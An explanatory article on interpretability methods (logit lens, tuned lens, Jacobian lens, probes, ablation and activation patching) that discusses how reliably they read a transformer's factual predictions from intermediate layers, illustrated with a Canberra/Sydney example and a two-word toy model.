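# Reading a language model's factual beliefs from its intermediate layers: how reliable it is, and why intermediate and final answers differ

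## How a transformer builds an answer layer by layer

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before producing an output. Each layer produces an intermediate state, a long list of numbers that anyone with access to the model's weights can record. Since 2020, researchers have developed several ways to turn these states into words. These methods might let researchers read a model's factual beliefs before it finishes answering and compare them with its final answer.

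Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", a model might show "Canberra" at a middle layer but output "Sydney", or the other way round. Whether the model had the right answer and lost it, or the intermediate reading was never an answer, depends on how the computation runs. This section traces the example through the layers.

### From text to vectors

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that form its vocabulary. The five words of the prompt are common enough that each will usually be a single token. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT* by the blogger nostalgebraist (2020). Rare words take several tokens, so a method that reads out one token at a time may show only part of a word. If it shows only "photo", an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,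 2026), the reader can't tell whether that is the start of "photoperiodism" or of some other word.

The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table of learned numbers. In the largest GPT-2, each row has 1,600 numbers. The model adds information about word order, producing five vectors, one for each position in the prompt. At this stage, the vector at "is" encodes little more than the token itself and contains no information about Australia.

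These vectors are the starting point of the residual stream, which is the vector the model keeps at each position. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream is central to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which layers pass information to one another. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later ones unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

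A standard layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of many heads that work in parallel. At "is", a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including its own, with the weights summing to one. It then passes the vectors at those positions through a learned matrix and adds the weighted total to the stream at "is":

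head output at position i = sum over j ≤ i of a(i, j) · x(j) · W

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, a(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to it, and W is the head's matrix, which determines which part of the information in x(j) moves to position i. A head that put most of its weight on "Australia" could copy something about the country into the vector at "is".

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this process as a memory lookup. On this view, the first matrix holds pattern detectors, and when a pattern is present, the MLP adds a matching vector from the second matrix to the stream. If a model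 stores its fact about Canberra this way, some detectors respond to "capital of" together with "Australia", and their matching vectors make the token "Canberra" more likely.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model predicts the next token from there. So people who study factual prompts usually read the state there, at "is". But the words "capital of" come before "Australia", so the model could already work out "Canberra" at the "Australia" position, and an attention head in a later layer could then move it to "is".

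### From the last vector to a probability

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at "is". Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead. The unembedding, a fixed matrix, then turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

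p(w) = exp(z(w)) / sum over all tokens v of exp(z(v))

where z(w) is the logit of token w. Only differences between logits matter. If "Canberra" has a logit of 15 and "Sydney" 14, "Canberra" is about 2.7 times as probable, and it would be just as far ahead with 5 against 4.

The model outputs a probability distribution over next words, which is not quite the same as an answer to a geography question. "The capital of Australia is" can continue with "Canberra", but also with "a", "located" or "not". The probability of "located" doesn't indicate which city the model would name, and a low probability for "Canberra" may only mean that the model assigns more probability to other ways of phrasing the sentence.

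### The running sum

The additive design fits in one line:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and F stands for everything that layer adds, attention and MLP together. Each layer has its own F. The notation also hides the fact that the attention part of F depends on the vectors at earlier positions. Applying the rule again and again, up to the final state h(L), gives

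h(L) = h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1))

so the final state is the state at any layer you like plus everything that the remaining layers add to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output in this form, and they read the whole process as iterative inference, in which each layer makes a small revision to a provisional guess about the next token.

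The logit lens, the simplest of the decoding methods, computes what the model would output if it stopped after layer l. It sets the terms added by later layers to zero and applies the final normalisation and unembedding to h(l) alone. This is possible because h(l) has the same length as h(L), and the readout accepts any vector of that length. The result is a full probability distribution over the vocabulary, called an intermediate prediction.

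This always produces a distribution, but the distribution may not mean anything, because ordinary training scores the model only on its final output. As nostalgebraist's post points out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function as GPT-2, but its intermediate readings would be gibberish. The post also gives two reasons to expect meaningful readings, though neither guarantees them. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so keeping the vector's format is the easy default. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

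The sum also doesn't have to move steadily towards the answer. Because the unembedding is linear, the logit for "Canberra" splits into contributions from the embedding and from each head and MLP, as Ferrando and colleagues show. Strictly, this requires treating the scaling factor in the final normalisation as fixed. Some contributions can be negative. An MLP at layer 18 might add 3 to the logit for "Canberra" and a head at layer 35 might subtract 4. Stopping at layer 20 would then miss a correction. In another case, it might miss the retrieval itself, if the head that moves "Canberra" over from the "Australia" position is at layer 25.

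Some current models keep several parallel residual streams at each position instead of a single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), the technical reports on two large language models, both describe a version of this design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Motif 3 uses four streams. The model combines the streams into one vector as the input to a layer, then distributes the layer's output back across them. A learned matrix of nonnegative weights, whose rows and columns each sum to one, mixes the streams from layer to layer. Reading an intermediate prediction from such a model requires first choosing how to combine the streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of these architectures, cautions that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

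### Comparing states and testing them

To measure how far an intermediate prediction lies from the final one, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P(w) · log( P(w) / Q(w) )

and it equals zero when the two are identical. Suppose the final output gives "Canberra" 80%, "Sydney" 10% and everything else 10%, while an intermediate prediction gives 40%, 50% and 10%. With logarithms to base 2, and with "everything else" counted as one item, the divergence of the final distribution from the intermediate one is about 0.57 bits. In the other direction it is about 0.76 bits. The measure is not symmetric, and so it is not a distance, a point that readers of nostalgebraist's post raised and that the post now concedes. It can also miss the thing one cares about. If "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 45% to 44% in one distribution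 and trails by the same margin in the other, the divergence is well under a thousandth of a bit, yet the leading answer has changed.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. Researchers could record the state at the end of many statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", label each statement true or false, and fit a linear function that predicts the label from the state. If the probe does well on new statements, the states carry information about truth, or about something correlated with truth in that collection. A flexible enough probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the states. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the probe on random labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the states carry the information.

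Unlike probes and the logit lens, ablation changes the model's computation. Researchers remove a component or a direction in the residual stream and measure how the output changes. Removing it can mean setting its value to zero, or replacing that value with its average over other inputs or its value on one other input. Setting values to zero can push the network into states that never occur in ordinary use, so performance may drop because the state is unusual, not because information was lost. Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because later components sometimes compensate for the damage.

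Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of France is", save the residual stream at "is" after layer 20, and use it to overwrite the state at the same place in a run on the Australia prompt. If the output changes from "Canberra" to "Paris", the saved state was enough to redirect the answer. Roughly, patching tests whether a state is sufficient for an output, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. Patching the whole vector copies all the information in it, including the country as well as the city, so researchers sometimes patch only a single direction or a small subspace.

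### Four questions about one reading

nostalgebraist's post described the logit lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step of processing. The scare quotes were in the original, and they are easy to drop. Between "a method printed this word at layer 20" and "the model believed this at layer 20" lie several separate claims, and a yes to one does not give a yes to the next. Suppose that the model has 40 layers, and that somebody decodes the state at "is" after layer 20.

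If a readout ranks "Canberra" first at a given layer, the answer can be decoded there. A failure shows only that this method couldn't decode the answer, because the result depends on the method as much as on the layer's state. For example, the logit lens might return nonsense at layer 12 where a lens with a trained correction returns "Canberra", and a probe might identify the right city at a layer where both of these fail.

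An answer decoded at layer 20 may differ from the model's output, because half of the updates are still to come. For example, "Canberra" can lead at layer 20 and "Sydney" at layer 40, the final layer. In that case the layer 20 answer was decodable but didn't predict the output. A match on a single prompt may be luck, so how well a layer predicts the output has to be measured over many prompts. It also matters whether the measure is how often the top tokens agree or how close the whole distributions are.

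A reader can predict the model's answer perfectly without finding anything that the later layers use. Suppose the state at layer 20 contains only "Australia" and "capital", and the model does not look up the city until layer 28. If a powerful reader has learned from the model's outputs which city goes with that pair, it will still print "Canberra" every time at layer 20. Alternatively, the layer 20 state may contain a faint trace of "Canberra", while a head at layer 30 brings a much stronger signal from the "Australia" position regardless of the state at "is". Deleting the trace would then barely change the output. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases from one in which the later layers build on the decoded information. Even then, an unchanged output does not prove that the information was unused, since a second copy may have replaced it.

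An intermediate state can also contain information that later layers use but that isn't a candidate answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes intermediate content that neither repeats the input nor predicts the next token. In the Australia example, this might be the general concept of a country, which later layers need but which would be an unlikely next word after "is".

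A state can cause a model's output without showing what the model believes. Suppose patching has shown that the "Canberra" state at layer 20 drives the output, and we then put a sentence in front of the prompt: "In the novel, Sydney is the capital of Australia." A reader may decode "Sydney" from the new state, the model may output "Sydney", and patching may confirm that the state causes the output. The model may still name Canberra when asked about the real country, because here it is only continuing a story. Even with the original prompt, the model might have learned that "Canberra" tends to follow those five words and yet name Sydney when asked which Australian city is the seat of the national government. "Canberra" would then be decodable at layer 20 and would both predict and cause the output, but most people would hesitate to say that the model believes Canberra is the capital.

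## The logit lens: decoding an unfinished state with the final readout

With Norm for the final normalisation and W_U for the unembedding, the logit lens reads the state after layer l as

lens logits = Norm( h(l) ) · W_U

The model's own logits come from the same formula with the final state h(L) in place of h(l), so the lens is equivalent to setting the later layers' contributions to zero. The method requires no training and one extra matrix multiplication per layer, which explains much of its popularity.

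Researchers apply the logit lens in slightly different ways. The plots in *interpreting GPT*, where nostalgebraist introduced the lens, use states that have been normalised but not multiplied by the normalisation's learned scale. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, reads each layer before the attention and again before the MLP, applying the normalisation that corresponds to each point. Learned scales differ between normalisations, so two papers can report somewhat different "logit lens" readings of the same state.

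### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it read part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came words of the right grammatical kind or register, and then better guesses. Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut" they gave "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" the lens gave "million" and then a comma, while the actual text had "billion", so in that case the model moved from one wrong answer to another.

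*interpreting GPT* also tracks how each layer ranks the model's final top word, because a layer's own top word doesn't show all of the progress toward the final output. By the middle layers, the final word usually ranked near the top of the vocabulary, even if the leading candidates were not yet in their final order. The KL divergence from the final distribution also shrank smoothly with depth. These results come from plots of a few short passages. The post gives no average over a large sample, so the results don't show how often a middle layer has the final answer.

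One example doesn't fit the gradual picture. The prompt begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then starts a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly continues with "plasma", but the lens ranks the word low until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the word already appears in the prompt. When he decoded the states at its first occurrence, "plasma" stayed unusually prominent through the layers. He guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later ones can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not preserved in the same way when they first appeared in the passage he plotted.

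The plasma case may be a real instance of late retrieval, in which a word is represented at an earlier position until an attention head moves it to the last one. A lens applied to the last position can't detect the word before that move.

### Why it works at all

The second of nostalgebraist's two reasons, after residual connections, was weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. If a change of size 1 in a single layer incurs a penalty of 1, ten changes of size 0.1 incur a total penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Spreading the same total change over ten layers therefore reduces the penalty to a tenth.

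In GPT-2, the input word disappears from the decoded distribution almost at once. After the first layer, the distribution is already closer in KL divergence to the output 47 layers later than to the input. If every layer changed the state only slightly, as the account above assumes, early states should still decode to the input word, and the shift towards the output should come gradually, somewhere in the middle. The jump looked smaller when divergence from the input was also measured, as readers had suggested, and the input word often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands. *interpreting GPT* does not resolve the discrepancy.

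Later measurements support the idea of gradual refinement more directly. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model built for interpretability research, Belrose and colleagues found that every layer's update moved the state in a direction that lowers the final readout's prediction error at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity never above 0.05 in absolute value, but far stronger than random vectors of the same dimension would give. When they removed layers one at a time, only removing the first did much damage.

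Removing one layer keeps all the others, which can still do most of the computation. A lens reading at layer 10 leaves out every layer after the tenth, so the removal result does not justify using the lens.

### A model with two words

A toy model shows how the logit lens can go wrong. Suppose a two-layer model has no normalisation and a vocabulary of only "Sydney" and "Canberra", whose rows in the unembedding are (1,0) and (0,1). The two entries of its state are then the two words' scores. Its input is "The capital of Australia is".

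After layer 1 the state is (2,1), and the lens gives "Sydney" a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. Layer 2 adds (0,3), so the final state is (2,4), and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.88. It looks as if layer 2 corrected a wrong answer from layer 1.

That may be right. Perhaps layer 2 retrieved the fact and would add nothing on a prompt such as "The largest city in Australia is". In that case, the state after layer 1 didn't yet contain the information needed to answer, and the lens correctly showed "Sydney" as the leading answer.

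But layer 2 might add (0,3) to every prompt, regardless of its subject. The model will then output "Canberra" unless "Sydney" leads by more than 3 after layer 1, and here it leads by only 1. In that case layer 1 has already determined the answer, and the lens gets it wrong because it leaves out the constant that layer 2 always adds. For a prompt that does favour Sydney, layer 1 might produce (5,1), and the final state (5,4) would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.73.

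On the Australia prompt, every number is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires running other prompts to see whether layer 2's contribution changes. The contribution could also be a mixture of the two. If layer 2 adds (0,2) on average and another (0,1) for this prompt in particular, then adding only the average to the state before layer 2 gives (2,3). "Canberra" then already leads with a probability of 0.73, without the part of the layer's contribution that is specific to this prompt.

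The lens can also give a misleading answer because of the format in which a layer stores its result. Suppose layer 1 stores its result rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1,2) instead of (2,1), and layer 2 rotates it back while adding its usual (0,3). Layer 2's total contribution is now (3,2), and the final state is again (2,4). The rotation loses no information and doesn't change the output, but the lens now gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 after layer 1.

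In this version the lens agrees with the output by luck. For the Sydney prompt above, the state after layer 1, (5,1), would be stored as (−1,5). The lens would then give "Canberra" a probability of more than 99%, but the model would still answer "Sydney".

### Failures in real models

Real models soon gave trouble. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. He tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the ones in between:

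extended lens logits = Norm( h(l) + F_L(h(l)) ) · W_U

where F_L is the last layer. This helped only in part. In an example that Belrose and colleagues show from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings before layer 21 are still uninterpretable.

The lens had a different problem with BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers, its top word was often the input token itself ("is" on the Australia prompt) rather than a guess about the next word. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed words and to score them, so a vector that has barely changed since the input decodes to its own token. Something similar may explain the repeated tokens in these two models, but the paper doesn't trace the cause.

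Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the lens favours some words over others. For each word in the vocabulary, they averaged the lens's probability over a large set of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of averages. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, they found a divergence of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

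A divergence of 4 bits means that, for a typical word in the model's output, the lens's average probability is too low by a factor of about 16. Missing information in the middle layers doesn't explain this, because a forecaster who hadn't seen the prompt could still give every word its average probability in the model's output and have a divergence of zero. The small Pythia model is also much weaker than the large one, yet its averages are nearly right. So the bias comes from how the lens reads the state. Anyone who knew the direction of the bias could bet against the readings and win, so Belrose and colleagues doubt that a sequence of readings can count as a belief being updated.

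They suggest several causes, one of which is the constant from the toy model. If the later layers' contributions don't average to zero, the network can come to rely on that average, and a state without it may be unlike any the readout normally receives. They consider zero a somewhat arbitrary replacement for those contributions.

Another cause is a handful of entries in the residual stream that vary far more than the rest and are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. Such an entry could distort a reading through the normalisation. Suppose the toy model has a third entry with zero weight in both cities' scores, and uses RMSNorm, which divides the state by its root mean square. With the state (2,1,0), "Sydney" gets a probability of 0.68. With (2,1,100), RMSNorm shrinks the first two entries almost to zero and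 "Sydney" gets 0.504, even though the difference between the cities in the stored state is the same.

Even with the two entries removed, the states of Pythia 12B vary in different ways at different depths. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record the directions in which the states vary from one input to another. The matrices were less alike the further apart the layers were, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones just before it. They call this representational drift. We would expect it if the model stored the same information in different directions at different depths, as in the rotated toy model. But new information would also change the covariance, so the measurement alone can't separate a change of format from a change of content. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer.

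These models date from 2019 to 2023, but the early layers have not become easier to read since. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) grouped the lens's top tokens by frequency and found that, in early layers, most came from outside the thousand most frequent. This is probably because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens, far more than any other, so even near-random picks would mostly come from it. The paper concludes that the lens's top tokens in early layers are hard to trust.

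### Additive updates are not linear ones

In the short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt objects to an architectural argument sometimes used to defend the lens. The argument is that the final state is a sum, so the state after layer 20 must be part of the answer, and the lens shows that part.

The state is the sum of all the contributions so far, but each layer's contribution depends on the state it receives. If we add a vector v to the state after layer 20, every later layer receives a different input and produces a different output, so we can't hold the later terms fixed. The final state therefore doesn't change by v, or by some simple function of v, because the MLPs are nonlinear, the normalisation rescales everything, and attention also draws on other positions.

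Hewitt adds that the sum has little to do with residual connections. Without them, a network's current state is still a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. If being such a sum made a network's states readable, every network's states would be readable.

The toy model also shows this, since (2,4) equals both (2,1) + (0,3) and (−1,2) + (3,2). After the first term, "Sydney" leads in the first sum and "Canberra" in the second. The addition alone doesn't show which leading answer reflects what the model had worked out by then.

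The lens could still work despite this. Hewitt thinks residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions in which additive changes carry through, which is close to nostalgebraist's explanation. Hewitt concludes that we can't assume in advance that the lens is valid and have to judge it by its results. That seems right to me, since the lens worked well on GPT-2 and badly on GPT-Neo, although both models add their updates in the same way.

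### How researchers use it now

The lens is still widely used, and papers differ considerably in how much they claim for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its output as the model's "current belief" at a given step, but cautions that early layers may be noisy. Others are more guarded. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the lens a standard readout with a "well-documented failure at middle layers". *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites the evidence that the lens can be brittle but still uses the standard version, and discusses that choice among its limitations. Barez and colleagues call the method correlational, not causal.

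The known errors matter more for some claims than for others. The character-counting study uses the lens to find where a model suppresses the correct answer. This assumes that a fall in the answer's score means something pushed it down. In the rotated toy model, "Canberra" falls from 0.95 after layer 1 to 0.88 in the output, but undoing the rotation shows that layer 2 raised its score by 3. A fall in the reading can therefore come from a change of format, so a claim of suppression needs other evidence as well.

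Lens readings are easier to check when the researcher knows what the state should contain. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written words. Its task is a chain of calculations in which every intermediate value is known, and the paper uses the lens as a "lightweight diagnostic" of whether a state already contains the right one. A misread state might match the correct value once by luck, as the rotated one did, but is unlikely to do so across many problems with different values. A low score, however, may only mean that the lens failed to read a value the state does contain.

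In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) apply the lens to models that convert words from one script to another. When Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, pieces of the word in Latin letters appear in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari does. To test this more broadly, they measure the share of generation steps at which such a piece is the lens's top prediction with a probability above 0.1. They look only at the last ten layers, where their examples had been readable, and describe the result as a sign of what can be decoded, not direct causal evidence.

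A lens with a general bias towards Latin letters could produce some of these Latin pieces. But they were more common here than an earlier study had found for translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks, and a constant bias should affect all the tasks alike. Gurgurov and colleagues also replaced the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B throughout generation. The model's answers switched from Latin script to Devanagari on every test prompt, while doing the same to five random heads had no effect. The result is strong evidence that the original five heads control the script. The experiment doesn't test whether the model needs the Latin spelling as a step towards the Devanagari one, as the lens readings suggest.

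*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies small looped transformers, which run the same three layers repeatedly. The models start from one entity and follow a chain of relations to another. In one type of model, the logit lens decoded the correct current entity every time at the position where the answer appears, even on inputs longer than any in training. In the other type, the entities appeared at successive positions along the chain. For this second type, the researchers replaced the state at the fifth position with the state at the same position from a run with a different starting entity. The next decoded entity changed to match in 90.6% of 64 cases, and the final answer did so in 73.4%.

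These are about the best conditions the lens could have, because both types of model run for varying numbers of passes during training, so the readout is scored after many different amounts of computation. Ordinary language models get no such training on their intermediate states, so the lens's success here is weak evidence of how well it will work on them.

In an ordinary model, the lens's top word for a state can differ from the answer the model gives when that state is copied into another run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without a technical background read states with the lens and copy them between runs. In the paper's main example, the model reads one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another that ends "The Colosseum is in the city of". At the word "Tower", after layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither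 would be a natural next word after "Tower", so the reading looks more like information about the building than a prediction of the next word. When a user copies that state into the Colosseum run at the same layer, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

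## Fitted lenses: what the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens recover

The logit lens went wrong in the toy model because it left out a constant that layer 2 always adds and couldn't undo a rotation in how layer 1 stored its result. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both keep the model's own normalisation and unembedding, but first multiply the state by a matrix specific to each layer. They get that matrix in different ways, so they can produce different words for the same state.

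### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in two steps. In place of the later layers' contributions, they first put a constant vector, learned separately for each layer. To deal with the drift between layers, they then added a learned matrix:

tuned lens logits = Norm( A(l) · h(l) + b(l) ) · W_U

Here A(l) is the matrix for layer l and b(l) is the constant added to the result, which makes the map affine. If A(l) is the identity matrix and b(l) is zero, the formula gives the logit lens.

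In the toy model, the right constant is layer 2's usual contribution, (0,3). Adding it to the Australia state before decoding turns (2,1) into (2,4), and the lens gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.88, as the model does. On the prompt that favours Sydney, the same constant turns (5,1) into (5,4), and the lens gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.73, which also matches the model's output. If layer 1 stores its results rotated by 90 degrees, the matrix can rotate them back first, and both readings stay correct.

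In a real model nobody knows the right matrix and constant, so Belrose and colleagues find them by training. They run the model on ordinary text and adjust A(l) and b(l) to make the average of

KL( final output ‖ tuned lens at layer l )

as small as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Training starts from the logit lens and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of maps for one model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

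The lens is trained to match the model's final output, whether or not that output is correct. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney", a lens that also gives "Sydney" scores well. If the lens were trained on correct answers instead, it could learn the geography itself, as a flexible probe can. Training on the model's own output, called distillation, removes the incentive to learn this extra information.

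*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tries both kinds of target, on sequences from artificial random processes with known next-token probabilities. At intermediate layers, the standard tuned lens came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did. The lens was not trained on those probabilities, so the paper concludes that the better prediction was already in the model. This is plausible but not certain, because an affine map is too simple to copy every quirk of the model's output, and smoothing out those quirks can also bring a prediction closer to the truth.

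The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B, and its average word probabilities were much closer to the model's own. In the GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the logit lens gave sensible readings only from layer 21, while the tuned lens gave them well before that.

A map trained for one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with little loss. In Pythia 12B the loss was greater between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity. If the layers only added information in a fixed format, a map trained on an earlier layer should have kept working at later ones, so the loss is some evidence that the format changes with depth. Fine-tuning seems to change the format less. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from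 it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

### Whether the lens and the model use the same features

An accurate forecast could still depend on features of the state that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

The first test, causal basis extraction, searches for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output. The researchers erase a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average over the dataset, then compute the KL divergence between the lens's output before and after. An optimiser looks for the direction with the largest average divergence, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Finally, the researchers erase each of these directions from the model's own state at that layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

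At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. But even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. Because the search starts from the lens, it can't find features that the model uses but the lens doesn't.

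A direction could also matter to both but in opposite ways, so that erasing it moves the lens towards "Sydney" and the model towards "Canberra". The test of stimulus-response alignment checks for this. The researchers take the ten most important directions at a layer and, at one token, replace the state's components along them with those from another input chosen at random. For every word w they record two changes:

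stimulus(w) = log q_after(w) − log q_before(w)

response(w) = log p_after(w) − log p_before(w)

where q is the lens's distribution and p the model's final one. After subtracting the average change from each list, they compute the cosine similarity between the two, giving more weight to words that were likely in the original output. The result is 1 if the lens and the model shift towards the same words in the same proportions, and −1 if they shift in exactly opposite ways. In Pythia 160M, the alignment was higher at later layers. At every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

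### A forecast can run ahead of the model

These results are good evidence that the lens and the model use many of the same features, but they don't show that the state already contains the word the lens prints.

Even an affine map can output "Canberra" from a state that holds only "Australia" and "capital", before the model has retrieved the answer. The matrix can give 2 points each to "Canberra" and "Sydney" for "Australia", and 2 points each to "Canberra" and "Paris" for "capital". "Canberra" then has 4 points and the other cities have 2 each, so the lens gives it a probability of 0.79 among the three.

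This lens could pass both causal tests. Erasing "Australia" from the state lowers the lens's score for "Canberra". It also removes information that the model's own lookup depends on, so the final output shifts away from "Canberra" too. Training doesn't discourage such shortcuts, because an accurate prediction lowers the loss however the map produces it.

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a study of how adapting a prompt changes a model's states, likewise treats tuned-lens and probe readings only as measures of available information. It also gives an example of a trained readout failing on unfamiliar states. A probe trained on states from the original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on such states, but between 0.16 and 0.73 on states from the adapted prompt. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered the scores similarly, so a lower score from a trained readout doesn't necessarily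 mean that information has disappeared.

### The Jacobian lens

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a model presumably has to work out "spider" first. A lens trained to predict the next word isn't trained to reveal this step, because "spider" would be a poor continuation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and used it to read such unspoken steps.

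The method starts from a small change. Add a small vector δ to the state at layer l and position t, run the remaining layers, and see how the final state at some position t′ moves. If δ is small enough, the movement is nearly linear:

change in h(L, t′) ≈ [ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t) ] · δ

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes as entry j of the earlier state changes.

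Within a single position, the chain rule gives the Jacobian layer by layer. A layer turns h into h + F(h), so a change δ comes out as δ + F′(h) · δ, where F′ is the derivative of the layer's contribution. Over all the remaining layers this makes

(I + F′(h(L−1))) · … · (I + F′(h(l+1))) · (I + F′(h(l)))

where I is the identity matrix. If we set every F′ to zero, only I remains, and we are back at the logit lens. The Jacobian therefore includes what Hewitt accused the additive argument of ignoring, the way later layers respond to a changed input, though only for small changes. Attention adds more routes, since a change at one position can also affect later ones.

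The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. For the lens, Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

Jacobian lens logits = Norm( J(l) · h(l) ) · W_U

The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one prompt. In a hypothetical set of ten prompts about Australia, strengthening the "Australia" direction in the state raises the score of the word "Australia" by 1 on every prompt. It also raises one other word by 3, a different one on each prompt, such as "Canberra" when the question is about the capital or "English" when it is about the language. On the capital prompt alone, the Jacobian ranks "Canberra" above "Australia". Averaged over all ten prompts, "Australia" still gets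 1 but "Canberra" gets only 0.3, so the lens prints "Australia", which better describes what the direction stands for. The average also includes later positions because a concept may only affect a word further on.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses that the matrix J(l) comes from the model's own local linear behaviour and is not trained to predict anything. It therefore has no training loss that would reward skipping ahead to the answer.

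The Jacobian lens also has no constant term. In the toy model, layer 2 adds (0,3) to the state for every prompt, so a small change in the state passes through unaltered and J is the identity. The lens therefore decodes (2,1) as "Sydney", the same mistake the logit lens makes. In the rotated version, J includes the rotation back, which turns (−1,2) into (2,1). This corrects the change of format, but the lens still outputs "Sydney" because it leaves out the constant.

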